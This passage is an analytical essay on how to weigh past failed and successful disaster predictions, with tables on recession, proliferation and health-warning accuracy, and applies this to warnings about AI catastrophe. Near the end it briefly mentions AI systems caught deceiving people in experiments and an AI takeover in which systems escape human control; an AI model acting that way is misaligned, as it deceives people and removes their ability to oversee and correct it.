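Denrell and Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They reason that because extreme events are rare, a careful forecaster who sees signs of one will usually conclude that the signs are misleading and predict something more ordinary. Forecasters who overreact to such signs make extreme predictions much more often, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, so they also make more of the correct ones.

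Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly change in inflation follows a bell curve around zero, and that each forecaster sees a clue equal to the true change plus an error that is typically just as large. Half of the variation in the clues is error, so the best forecast is half the clue. A rise counts as extreme if it is more than two standard deviations above zero, which happens in about 2.3% of years.

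| | Careful forecaster, who halves the clue | Overreacting forecaster, who takes the clue at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts an extreme rise | 0.23% of years | 7.9% of years |
| Does so correctly | 0.14% of years | 1.4% of years |
| Precision of these predictions | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error, all years | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreacting forecaster makes ten times as many correct extreme predictions as the other forecaster, but has twice the average squared error. If the two kinds are equally common, someone who has just correctly predicted an extreme rise has about a 91% chance of being the overreacting kind.

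Denrell and Fang also ran two laboratory experiments. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell 2013), an interview with *Harvard Business Review*, summarizes Denrell's results. People who made wild bets that paid off were on average the worst predictors, though others remembered them for their successes. According to Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, the wild predictions came from people who tolerated risk and didn't mind standing apart from the crowd.

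Denrell and Fang studied three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economists. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall record, with an average error of 41.5%, compared with 17.4% for the others. Sung Won Sohn made the most accurate forecasts in the last period because he was one of the few to expect high inflation. He credited a visit to a California manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

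Denrell and Fang's study is thin evidence about disasters. A post on the finance blog Daily Speculations objects that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and that a forecast counted as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. If the average forecast of inflation was 2%, a forecast of 2.5% was extreme, though it did not predict a catastrophe. The post adds that the reported correlation of 0.53 between extreme forecasts and average error is partly automatic, because forecasters far from the consensus will have large errors whenever the consensus is about right. This is true, but it is close to Denrell and Fang's point. The short period is a more serious weakness, because it did not include a financial crisis.

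Denrell also overstates the result when he says successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all". In the invented example, 61% of the careful forecaster's extreme predictions came true, so a listener who knew how rarely the forecaster made them should have taken them very seriously.

The career of Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst, fits the pattern Denrell and Fang describe. In October 2007 she correctly warned that Citigroup, then one of the world's largest banks, would have to cut its dividend, and one of the headlines Lerch and colleagues collected calls her "a seer on banks". In December 2010 she predicted on American television that there could soon be 50 to 100 or more sizable defaults by cities and counties, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nothing close to that happened. Millions of people heard the second warning because she had been right the first time. Roubini's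 later warnings also reached a large audience because of his earlier success, and most of them were too vague to score.

### How Baldwin got the blame

Politicians have another reason to rewrite the record. After a disaster, they want to be counted among those who saw it coming, which is easier if someone else is blamed for missing it.

According to *Baldwin's Reputation* (Williamson 2004), Stanley Baldwin, three times prime minister, was the most respected figure in British public life in the years after he retired in May 1937. By the summer of 1940, much of the country believed he had hidden the German threat and failed to rearm. The main evidence was a speech of November 12, 1936, in which he claimed to speak with "appalling frankness". He asked whether "this pacific democracy" would have rallied if he had told voters that Germany was rearming and Britain must do the same, and said he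 could think of nothing more certain to lose an election. Critics read this as a confession that he had deceived voters to win the 1935 election.

Baldwin was talking about 1933 and 1934, and went on to say that in 1935 he had asked for a mandate to rearm and won it. He warned repeatedly of the danger from dictatorships, starting in late 1933, announced a larger air force in July 1934, and told voters in 1935 that he would not stay in office without the power to strengthen all the armed forces. Williamson accepts that historians can reasonably debate whether Britain rearmed fast enough, but not whether Baldwin had called for rearmament.

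Churchill, whose own forecasts were mixed, helped spread the false version. In 1938 he published a volume of speeches meant to show how much he had foreseen. Its extract from Baldwin's speech stopped before the sentence about the mandate. The volume also left out, without saying so, about 230 words of Churchill's own speech in the same debate, including his statement that Baldwin had "fought, and largely won" the election on rearmament. The editor nevertheless told readers that he had omitted none of Churchill's statements because they were politically inconvenient.

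The worst damage came in July 1940 from *Guilty Men*, a bestseller that three journalists wrote under the name "Cato" after the British retreat from Dunkirk. All three worked for Lord Beaverbrook, whose newspapers had supported appeasement and insisted until August 1939 that there would be no war. One of them, Michael Foot, had stood for Labour in 1935 and attacked Baldwin for seeking "a mandate for rearmament". The historian A. L. Rowse, another Labour candidate that year, had told voters that Britain was already "perfectly well equipped for all defensive purposes". In 1941 he accused Baldwin of betraying the British people.

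Williamson argues that this story lasted because it suited nearly everyone. Blaming a few men let every party, newspaper and voter forget what they had said in 1935, and let a surprising number of people claim they had agreed with Churchill all along. Reginald Bassett, a political scientist, pointed out the misquotation in 1948, to little effect. Historians dropped the charge in the 1960s, but in 2003 Williamson still found it in most current biographical dictionaries and encyclopedias. Anyone who used such books to score the forecasts of the 1930s would conclude that Baldwin missed a danger he had warned about, and would overlook the false reassurances of several of his accusers.

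British politicians revised the history of the 2008 crisis in much the same way. Vince Cable of the Liberal Democrats became known as the politician who had predicted it. In November 2003 he had asked the chancellor, Gordon Brown, whether economic growth depended on consumers running up record debts against overpriced houses. He gave no date for a crash, and house prices rose for another four years. He was also only partly right about the cause. British banks failed mainly because they could not renew their short-term loans and had lost heavily on American mortgage bonds and commercial property. Their losses on British home loans were fairly small.

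Neither Labour nor Conservative leaders had warned of the financial crisis before it happened. Afterwards, the Conservatives blamed the Labour government for weak regulation and overspending. But in August 2007, a month before the run on the mortgage bank Northern Rock, a Conservative policy group had seen no need to keep regulating mortgage lending, and in September the party promised to match Labour's spending plans for three years. Labour ministers blamed American lenders, although Brown had told business leaders in 2005 that regulation would have "a limited touch".

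### Lists of failed prophecies

Skeptics also select by outcome. They collect the most absurd warnings of disasters that never happened, and some of the best-known examples are misquotations or fakes. A fake *Time* magazine cover, dated 1977 and about how to survive the coming ice age, often circulates as proof that scientists once predicted global cooling. Somebody made it by altering a 2007 cover about global warming. A few scientists did expect cooling in the 1970s, and some magazines reported their predictions. But when Thomas Peterson and two colleagues reviewed the scientific papers from 1965 to 1979, they found 7 that predicted cooling and 44 that predicted warming.

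In the late 1980s, the climate scientist James Hansen told the journalist Bob Reiss that a highway on the west side of Manhattan would be under water in 40 years if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Recalling the conversation in a 2001 interview, Reiss gave the deadline as 20 years and left out the condition, which made an untested conditional forecast look like a failed one. He later confirmed the original deadline and condition. Critics of *The Limits to Growth* make a similar mistake when they treat its table of metal reserves as a set of predictions.

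Other lists rely on people few experts ever took seriously, such as Harold Camping, a radio preacher who announced that Judgment Day would fall on May 21, 2011. Camping worked out the date from the Bible, so his failure is very weak evidence of how well epidemiologists or economists forecast. These lists also tend to leave out disasters that people averted, such as the destruction of the ozone layer.

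Even an accurate list of failed forecasts can mislead. Firm A issued 100 warnings of financial crisis, of which 5 came true, and Firm B issued 4, of which 2 came true. A skeptic could accurately list all 97 false alarms and conclude that such warnings are wrong 93% of the time. That is true of the two firms combined, but a reader who therefore ignored Firm B would miss warnings that came true half the time. Admirers of Firm A could mislead readers too, by publishing an accurate list of its 5 successes and omitting its 95 false alarms.

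A one-sided list may influence readers even when they notice that it is one-sided. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people either a set of successful companies whose founders had all dropped out of college or a set whose founders had all graduated, then asked them to bet on a new company. The examples influenced the participants' bets, even though the participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

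## How often warnings of disaster are right

No complete count of catastrophe predictions exists, so nobody knows what share of them came true. A count would have to include every warning ever given, even those in forgotten newsletters, sermons and committee reports. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an essay on forecasts for 2011, points out that pundits make so many predictions that a few are bound to come true. With so many predictions, it is also impossible to list all the ones that failed.

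Even a full list would be hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has looked into old long-range forecasts, notes that many are too imprecise to judge, and that the data needed to judge others may be secret, unreliable or missing. The scorer would also have to decide what counts as one warning. Suppose a health official warned every year from 2005 to 2019 that a pandemic was coming. That could count as one warning that came true, for a precision of 100%, or as fifteen warnings of which only the last came true, for a precision of 7%.

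What researchers do have is partial counts, from fields where somebody kept records. The most complete one covers recessions.

### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It used the same Consensus Forecasts and definition of a recession as Ahir and Loungani. Economists publish a growth forecast whether or not they expect a recession, so this record includes correct forecasts of no recession. For most kinds of disaster, correct forecasts that nothing would happen are missing from the record.

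The data cover 1,306 cases, each being one country in one year, and 153 of them were recessions. If a forecast of falling output counts as a warning, the record looks like this at four dates before and during the year in question:

| | April, year before | October, year before | April, same year | October, same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 5 | 14 | 84 | 118 |
| False alarms | 8 | 18 | 27 | 33 |
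| Misses | 148 | 139 | 69 | 35 |
| Correct all-clears | 1,145 | 1,135 | 1,126 | 1,120 |
| Precision of warnings | 38% | 44% | 76% | 78% |
| Hit rate | 3.3% | 9.2% | 55% | 77% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.7 | 5.9 | 23 | 27 |

In April of the year before, economists predicted only 13 recessions and were right about 5 of them (38%). Recessions occurred in 12% of all cases, so one was about three times as likely after a warning as in an average year. But economists missed 148 of the 153 recessions. Overall, they were right in 1,150 cases, three fewer than if they had always predicted no recession.

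By October of the recession year, the forecasts were much better, with a precision of 78% and a hit rate of 77%, though economists still missed 35 recessions. By then the year was three-quarters over, and it was too late to prepare.

The 38% figure rests on only 13 warnings, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 70%. The International Monetary Fund's own April forecasts did a little worse, with 6 hits and 14 false alarms. An and colleagues also split the record at the Great Recession. In the earlier part, economists missed all 70 recessions this far ahead, so all five hits came in the later part.

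A growth forecast also sets a high bar for a warning, because it counts only if the number is negative. An economist who sees a 30% chance of recession will normally still forecast positive growth, since that remains the likelier outcome. In 134 of the 153 recessions, the average forecast had come down by October of the year before, so many economists did expect trouble, but not enough to push growth below zero. If they had published probabilities, the hit rate would probably look better and the precision worse.

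An and colleagues note that in many of the false alarms, economists predicted a slight fall in output and it rose slightly instead. In a yes-or-no count, that small error counts the same as forecasting a depression before a boom.

Economists missed far more recessions than they wrongly predicted. Chadefaux similarly found that investors tend to underestimate the risk of war. Fear of looking alarmist could explain the missed recessions, but economists miss booms too. Even in December of a boom year, their growth forecasts for that year were about 1.5 percentage points too low. According to An and colleagues, this suggests a lack of information more than a lack of incentive.

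Few of these recessions were catastrophes. Output fell by about 2% on average in rich countries and 3% in poorer ones. The table therefore gives the precision of recession forecasts by cautious professionals. Independent commentators' warnings of a great depression could easily have much lower precision.

### Health and environmental alarms

For the European Environment Agency's second report on early warnings, Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for examples of needless precaution. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and agreed that four of them were. For the first report, the agency had invited industry representatives in 2001 to submit examples, and received none it considered suitable. Such examples would support critics of regulation, who often say that governments overreact to imaginary dangers. These critics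 usually object to the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm before scientists have proved it.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
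| Removing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

In the saccharin case, the US government required a warning label because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists later concluded that the cause was specific to rats. The other three false positives were the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, the long American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because officials expected a crop disease to devastate the harvest again.

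Hansen and Tickner count a warning as false only if regulators acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gives at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose it. This definition suits the question of whether governments regulate too much, but it works badly for measuring how often warnings are right, because a false warning is still false if the government ignores it. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, and frightened parents kept their children from being vaccinated, but it is not among the four false warnings because no government restricted the vaccine. But the 11 unregulated cases also include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure thousands of women.

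Some of the other verdicts are generous to the people who gave warnings. Hansen and Tickner class acid rain as a real risk because it damaged sensitive high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. But the official assessment they cite found no known harm to most forests, so a prediction that forests would die everywhere would have been a false alarm. They defend the halt in building American nuclear plants partly by arguing that nuclear electricity was expensive, but its cost is irrelevant to whether warnings about accidents were correct.

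Any precision figure drawn from the list depends heavily on these choices. If the four accepted cases are the only false warnings, 28 of 32 were right, or 88%. If the unregulated and unresolved cases were all false too, the figure is 28 of 75, or 37%. Neither figure measures the precision of health warnings in general, because the list came from critics looking for false alarms. Correct warnings that nobody disputes, such as the one that smoking causes lung cancer, would not be on it.

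Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments ignored. Their evidence doesn't support that comparison, because the agency had deliberately collected ignored dangers for its reports and nobody has fully counted either ignored dangers or false positives. They do show that lists of false alarms are unreliable, since nearly a third of the cases on their list were real risks.

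Allan Mazur, of Syracuse University, used a fairer sample, one not limited to alleged failures. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he started with 31 cases from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had chosen because they were publicly controversial, and judged each warning by what scientists had learned since. Mazur found that warnings from scientists who worked at established institutions and followed normal scientific practice were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates, a difference that a single figure for how often health warnings are true would hide.

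### What experts called certain or impossible

In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock sat on a committee about American-Soviet relations, noticed that its eminent members contradicted one another with complete confidence, and decided to test such experts. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics, who had more than 12 years of experience on average, and required them to give probabilities. Collins writes in *Expert Political Judgment* that for a typical question they rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

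Tetlock published the results, drawn from 82,361 forecasts, in 2005. A review of his later book, *Superforecasting*, gives the best-known ones: about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not happen.

The experts were overconfident, but how confident they were still helped predict what would happen. When exactly one of three outcomes must occur, one picked at random has a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2. Events the experts called certain happened 73% of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1, so a listener who heard "certain" should have multiplied the odds by about 5.4. A listener who heard "impossible" should have cut them to about a third.

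Tetlock mostly asked about ordinary events, such as changes in growth or government, which are far more common than catastrophes, so the 15% figure doesn't show that disasters experts dismiss have a 15% chance of happening. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that the economist Bryan Caplan thinks Tetlock is too hard on experts, because Tetlock avoided questions with obvious answers, on which experts would have done well.

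A smaller set of his forecasts is closer to the subject of disaster. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers once the last deadline had passed. Counting every probability above 50% as a warning gives these results:

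| | Specialists in nuclear proliferation | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 66 | 83 |
| Hits | 51 | 46 |
| False alarms | 15 | 37 |
| Precision of warnings | 77% | 55% |
| Hit rate | 74% | 41% |
| Likelihood ratio | about 39 | about 19 |

The specialists gave fewer false alarms for each correct warning than the non-specialists did, and they also missed fewer real cases. Expertise made almost no difference on questions about which countries' borders would change. When specialists predicted a change, they were right 76% of the time, compared with 73% for non-specialists, and both groups missed nearly two-thirds of the changes.

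The nuclear results are weaker evidence than they seem. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly became nuclear powers, so the 97 hits are many people's forecasts about the same three countries, and India had already exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The sample included only 4 specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also say they chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

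The 50% cutoff also excludes most warnings of catastrophe. In 1997 Tetlock asked the same people how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The specialists' average answer was 11% and the others' was 18%. An 18% chance of nuclear war is alarming, but a count of forecasts above 50% would treat it as a prediction of no war.

### How often great disasters happen

Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters contain 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade. That is a base rate of about one every 50 years, or 2% a year. All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics.

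Few disasters kill at least 1% of humanity. World War II did, but COVID-19 did not. Even the WHO's estimate of 15 million deaths in two years is only about 0.2% of humanity. Events that kill ten times as large a share of the population seem to be about ten times as rare, so the rate is roughly 2% a year for disasters that kill 1% of humanity and 0.2% a year for those that kill 10%. Over 25 years, these rates imply a 40% chance of at least one disaster that kills 1% and a 5% chance of one that kills 10%.

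Both rates are rough. Historians have better records of recent centuries, so the lists probably omit some early disasters. No disaster of this size has happened since China's great famine ended in 1961. Better farming may have lowered the risk, but the 65-year gap does not prove it, because even at a risk of 2% a year, there would be a 27% chance of a gap that long.

These figures are a starting point for judging a new warning. Anyone who uses them has already chosen a reference class (the set of past cases to compare the new one with), and that choice is especially contentious for AI.

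### How far a warning should move the odds

Updating a base rate after a warning means converting the rate to odds, multiplying by the likelihood ratio and converting back to a probability. For the recession forecasts made in April of the year before, the starting odds were 153 to 1,153, or 0.133. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4.7 gives odds of 0.625, or 5 to 8, which is the 38% in the table.

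The same calculation shows how often equally good warnings of rarer disasters would be right. The table uses the likelihood ratios of those recession forecasts and of Finley's tornado forecasts. Nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for warnings of worldwide catastrophe, so the first two rows are only illustrations.

| Disaster and base rate | After a warning from someone who always warns (ratio 1) | After a warning as good as the recession forecasts (4.7) | After a warning as good as Finley's (21) |
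|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 10% of humanity, 0.2% a year | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Kills 1% of humanity, 2% a year | 2% | 9% | 30% |
| Recession, 12% a year | 12% | 38% | 74% |

If a forecaster as skilled as Finley warned of disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, 96% of the warnings would be wrong, even though each one should raise the estimated probability of disaster 20-fold. Worthless warnings about very rare events would also mostly be wrong, so distinguishing useful warnings from worthless ones requires comparing their success rate with the base rate, or knowing how often the forecaster gave no warning.

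Warnings issued every year, like Firm A's warnings of a crisis, give no information beyond the base rate. Forecasters who warn too readily, but not constantly, still provide some information, though less as their warnings become more frequent. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) illustrates this with idealized curves based on forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give accurate probabilities for world events. Each row below shows how many false alarms a forecaster must accept to catch a given share of events.

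| Share of events caught | Superforecasters' false-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Ordinary forecasters' false-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 3.1 | 31% | 1.6 |
| 84% | 50% | 1.7 | 67% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 96% | 1.03 |

A superforecaster who wants to miss almost nothing has to raise the alarm in 90% of quiet periods, so the alarm means very little. Tetlock and colleagues would rather have forecasters state probabilities and let officials decide when a probability is high enough to act on. That decision depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and forecasters have no special knowledge of that.

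### When to act on an unlikely warning

A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of the disaster.

Suppose a town lies below an old dam that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in any rainy season. Evacuating the town for the season costs $20 million and would prevent $1.6 billion in losses if the dam collapsed, including a value for the lives saved. The town should evacuate if the chance of collapse is above 20 ÷ 1,600, or 1.25%, so it should not evacuate in an ordinary season. If an engineer whose warnings have a likelihood ratio of 20 reports a dangerous crack, the chance rises to about 2%. The town should then evacuate, because the expected benefit is about $31 million, which is more than the $20 million cost.

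About 98 of every 100 such evacuations would be unnecessary. The town would spend $2 billion on all 100 and avoid losses of about $3.1 billion in the two seasons when the dam broke. Residents who judged the engineer by how often the warnings came true would stop listening after a few seasons in which the dam held, which would be a mistake because the evacuations save more money than they cost.

The rule supports acting on some unlikely warnings but not others, because false alarms also do harm. If each needless evacuation makes people slower to leave next time, and that loss of trust is valued at another $15 million, the threshold rises to 2.2% and the same warning no longer justifies leaving. A government that takes precautions against everything will also run out of money.

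Nassim Nicholas Taleb, author of *The Black Swan*, a book about rare and extreme events, argues with his colleagues that forecasting tournaments provide no useful information about the most extreme disasters. For threats that can multiply and spread through a whole system, they favor precaution even if it means many false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues reply that this approach still relies on probabilities without stating them, because Taleb's group accepts that some claims of danger are frivolous, and nobody can tell those from serious ones without some idea of how likely each is. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, and people have told such stories about genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva.

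Tetlock and colleagues make the stronger case in that argument, but Taleb is right that good forecasters may be of little help where the stakes are highest. The town needed to know only whether the risk was above or below about 1 in 80, and a careful engineer can often tell. If a precaution would prevent a loss 10,000 times its cost, the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and no forecaster has a long enough record to show that they can distinguish a risk of that size from one of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of their methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. For such threats, the cost of a precaution is usually much easier to estimate than the probability of the disaster, so it makes sense to begin with cheap precautions.

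## Does the record of failed predictions count against AI risk?

Many skeptics see no need to weigh the downsides of precautions against the chance of an AI catastrophe. They point out that people have predicted the end of civilization many times, and civilization is still here.

Mueller gave the clearest recent version of this argument in September 2026. He recalls that after World War I, the British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. After World War II, the American diplomat Joseph Grew called war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world", and the historian Arnold Toynbee thought even larger wars were coming. The Cold War instead ended with almost no fighting. In Mueller's account, the alarmists then moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and now to AI. CSIS adds that the *New Republic* announced an age of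 famine in 1964, but obesity became widespread instead.

Mueller does not set his argument out in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. Predictions that civilization will be ruined have nearly always failed.
2. Warnings that AI will ruin civilization are predictions of this kind.
3. Nothing important sets the AI warnings apart from the ones that failed.
4. An AI catastrophe is therefore very unlikely.

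Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Warnings from someone who is always raising the alarm, like the invented Firm A, which warns of a financial crisis every year, give no information about how likely the danger is. Failed predictions can therefore show that a warning about AI is weak evidence of danger, but concluding that the danger is small requires some other estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

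### What the failed predictions were about

Mueller's examples are mixed. The prediction that a war would wipe out European civilization was partly right, since the war came and killed tens of millions of people, but European civilization survived. Grew predicted a war, not the end of the world, and most people who worried about Japan in the 1980s feared industrial competition.

The failure rate depends on how bad a predicted disaster has to be to count. If predictions of mass death count, the record includes some successes, such as Churchill's warnings about Germany and the early forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. Every prediction of the end of civilization has failed, but limiting the record to those predictions would exclude several of Mueller's examples.

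Mueller also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's argument that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If restraint is why earlier disasters did not happen, some of the warnings may have been correct about what would happen without it. The record would then also be a reason to restrain AI rather than to stop worrying about it.

Both sides often use single examples. Skeptics have cited old fears about coffee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks advanced AI is dangerous, likes to recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, about a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A single example is enough to refute only someone who is completely certain.

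### Nobody survives to record an extinction

If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. Anyone who looks back over such predictions will therefore find that all of them failed, however dangerous the past was. *Memetic Judo #1* calls this survivorship bias.

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each face 20 predicted extinctions. On 500 of them, the threats are imaginary. On the other 500, each threat has a 10% chance of killing everyone, so the chance of surviving all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and about 61 of these planets survive. Historians on those 61 planets will find that all 20 predictions failed, just as historians on the safe planets will, and they may well dismiss the predictions as foolish even though the threats were real.

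A historian on one of these planets can learn something from the record, even though no living historian could have found a different one. Of the 561 planets that still have historians, 500 are safe, so a historian who doesn't know which kind of planet this is should be 89% confident that it is safe, up from 50% before the threats arrived. Philosophers dispute whether the same reasoning works when there is only one planet. John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that it does. A prisoner who survives a volley from fifty marksmen could not have observed any other result, yet has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss.

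The selection effect therefore weakens the skeptics' evidence but doesn't eliminate it, and it applies to less of that evidence than people who warn about AI sometimes imply. It hides only disasters that leave no one to record them. The famines Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of survivors, as would most of the wars and economic collapses on skeptics' lists, so we would know if they had happened.

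The selection effect doesn't remove the evidence from smaller disasters, because they leave survivors who remember them. A world full of threats capable of killing everyone should also produce many disasters that kill a third or a half of humanity. History contains a number of wars, famines and plagues that killed a few percent of the world's people, but very few that killed a tenth. This record is less reassuring about AI, because some people who fear AI expect a system capable of taking over to do so completely, without a smaller disaster first.

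Survivorship bias makes our survival so far less reassuring, but it gives no reason to expect extinction, so the case for danger has to rest on other evidence.

### Trains, electricity and particle colliders

The venture capitalist Sarah Guo has claimed that people once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world. Trains and electricity did cause scares. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the shaking and speed of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad, and railway by-laws required "insane persons" to travel in a separate carriage. In 1889, after a lineman named John Feeks died in the tangle of wires above a New York street, the public demanded that the electricity companies bury their cables.

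The fears of railway madness and of overhead wires were both about local harm, though only the second was sensible. No group of engineers or scientists appears to have thought trains or electricity might kill everybody.

The fear about the Large Hadron Collider is a closer match. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the collider, claiming that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that built it, had a detailed safety case that leading physicists supported. The alarm came from outsiders, and the experts had good grounds for rejecting it.

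With AI, many of the alarmed people are experts, including Russell and two of the researchers who did most to develop modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making its systems follow human intentions. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, which may be the figure Mueller was mocking. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, wrote in November 2026 that there was a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year people would be unable to live normally because of AI that does not do what its makers intend. His estimate included wars and released bioweapons as well as death or enslavement. Other experts think these figures are far too high, but nobody has produced a safety case for AI comparable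 to CERN's.

This makes AI more comparable to nuclear war, which many well-informed people also feared, than to the technology scares. Mueller's argument still applies, because his best examples are about war rather than trains. But without the technology scares, it depends on far fewer predictions, and several of them concern the same nuclear war, which could still happen.

Comparing AI warnings with successful warnings has a similar weakness, because the successful ones concerned dangers with precedents. Churchill had lived through one war with Germany when he warned of another. Rajan had seen the panic of 1998, and the researchers who warned about bat coronaviruses had just studied SARS. An AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power, has never happened on any scale. Shumer's comparison with February 2020 therefore assumes too much, because by then the virus had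 filled hospitals in Wuhan and forecasters like Fox only had to extrapolate its spread.

The ozone layer may be the most useful precedent. When Molina and Rowland published their warning, nobody had ever seen an industrial gas damage it, but they were right because chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory. People can predict an unprecedented disaster, but they need good evidence about its cause.

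### How to recognize a sound warning

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, who had also worked at the White House, looked for marks that set sound warnings apart in their book *Warnings* (2017). They studied people whose correct warnings had gone unheeded, among them the scientist who foresaw what a hurricane like Katrina would do to New Orleans and the investigator who exposed Bernard Madoff's fraud years before it collapsed. They call such people Cassandras, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. From these cases they drew a checklist in four parts:

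| What to examine | Typical signs of an unheeded but correct warning | How well warnings about AI fit |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | The disaster has never happened before, or sounds outlandish | Very well |
| The forecaster | Proven expertise, reliance on data, a questioning mind, a sense of personal responsibility | Well on expertise, less well on data |
| The decision-makers | Nobody is clearly responsible, or those in charge don't understand the subject | Fairly well |
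| The critics | They have careers or money at stake, or demand more certainty than anyone could have | Well for some critics, badly for others |

For AI, Clarke and Eddy chose Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher who had been warning about it since the early 2000s. Hinton and Bengio, who went public with their fears later, meet the test of expertise much better. The test of data is harder to pass. In 2017 the case for AI risk rested almost entirely on argument. Researchers have since caught AI systems deceiving people in experiments, but no experiment measures how likely such behavior is to lead to an AI takeover.

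The checklist explains why people ignore correct warnings much better than it identifies which warnings are correct. A warning that sounds outlandish and has no precedent may come from a Cassandra or a crank, and officials will ignore both. Like Bezemer, Clarke and Eddy studied only forecasters who had been right, but some who gave false alarms would have scored well too. Ehrlich, for example, was a trained biologist who cited figures and felt a duty to speak out, though his specialty was butterflies and his figures covered only a few harvests. Meredith Whitney, one of Clarke and Eddy's successful forecasters, later predicted the wave of city defaults that never came.

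Expertise and data deserve more weight than the other items, because they bear on whether the forecaster is right. Will Petillo's *Memetic Judo #1* relies on expertise alone. It separates religious prophecies from warnings that many relevant experts supported, finds that most of the expert warnings described real threats, and concludes that people should assume the danger from AI is real unless they prevent it. The distinction is good and fits Mazur's finding that health warnings were more reliable when they came from established scientists. But Petillo's tally has only four entries, and only the ozone warning has strong independent evidence of what would have happened if nobody had acted.

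Financial interest is another test, but it is harder to apply to AI than Clarke and Eddy's table suggests. Critics who work for AI companies have an interest in playing down the danger. According to Wennerberg, the technology writer Paris Marx suspects the companies of exaggerating it, and calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes their products seem more powerful and draws attention from ordinary harms. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, spread fear of his rival's alternating current. It is stranger for a company to frighten people about its own product. Wennerberg assumes that the researchers are sincere, which seems right for most of them, although they could still be wrong.

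Another difference is that people can now do far more damage. *Memetic Judo #1* uses an idea from Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns against the race to build more powerful systems, that each technology has a "blast radius". A sword can do more harm than a club, an accident at an explosives factory can flatten a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities. If the largest radius keeps growing, it will eventually cover the Earth. This is a good reason to discount failed prophecies from before 1945, when nobody had the means to destroy civilization. It doesn't show that AI will be the technology that destroys civilization, and it leaves out defenses, which have also grown. For example, scientists might now develop a vaccine within a year for a plague that would have killed millions in 1700.

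### One danger and several reference classes

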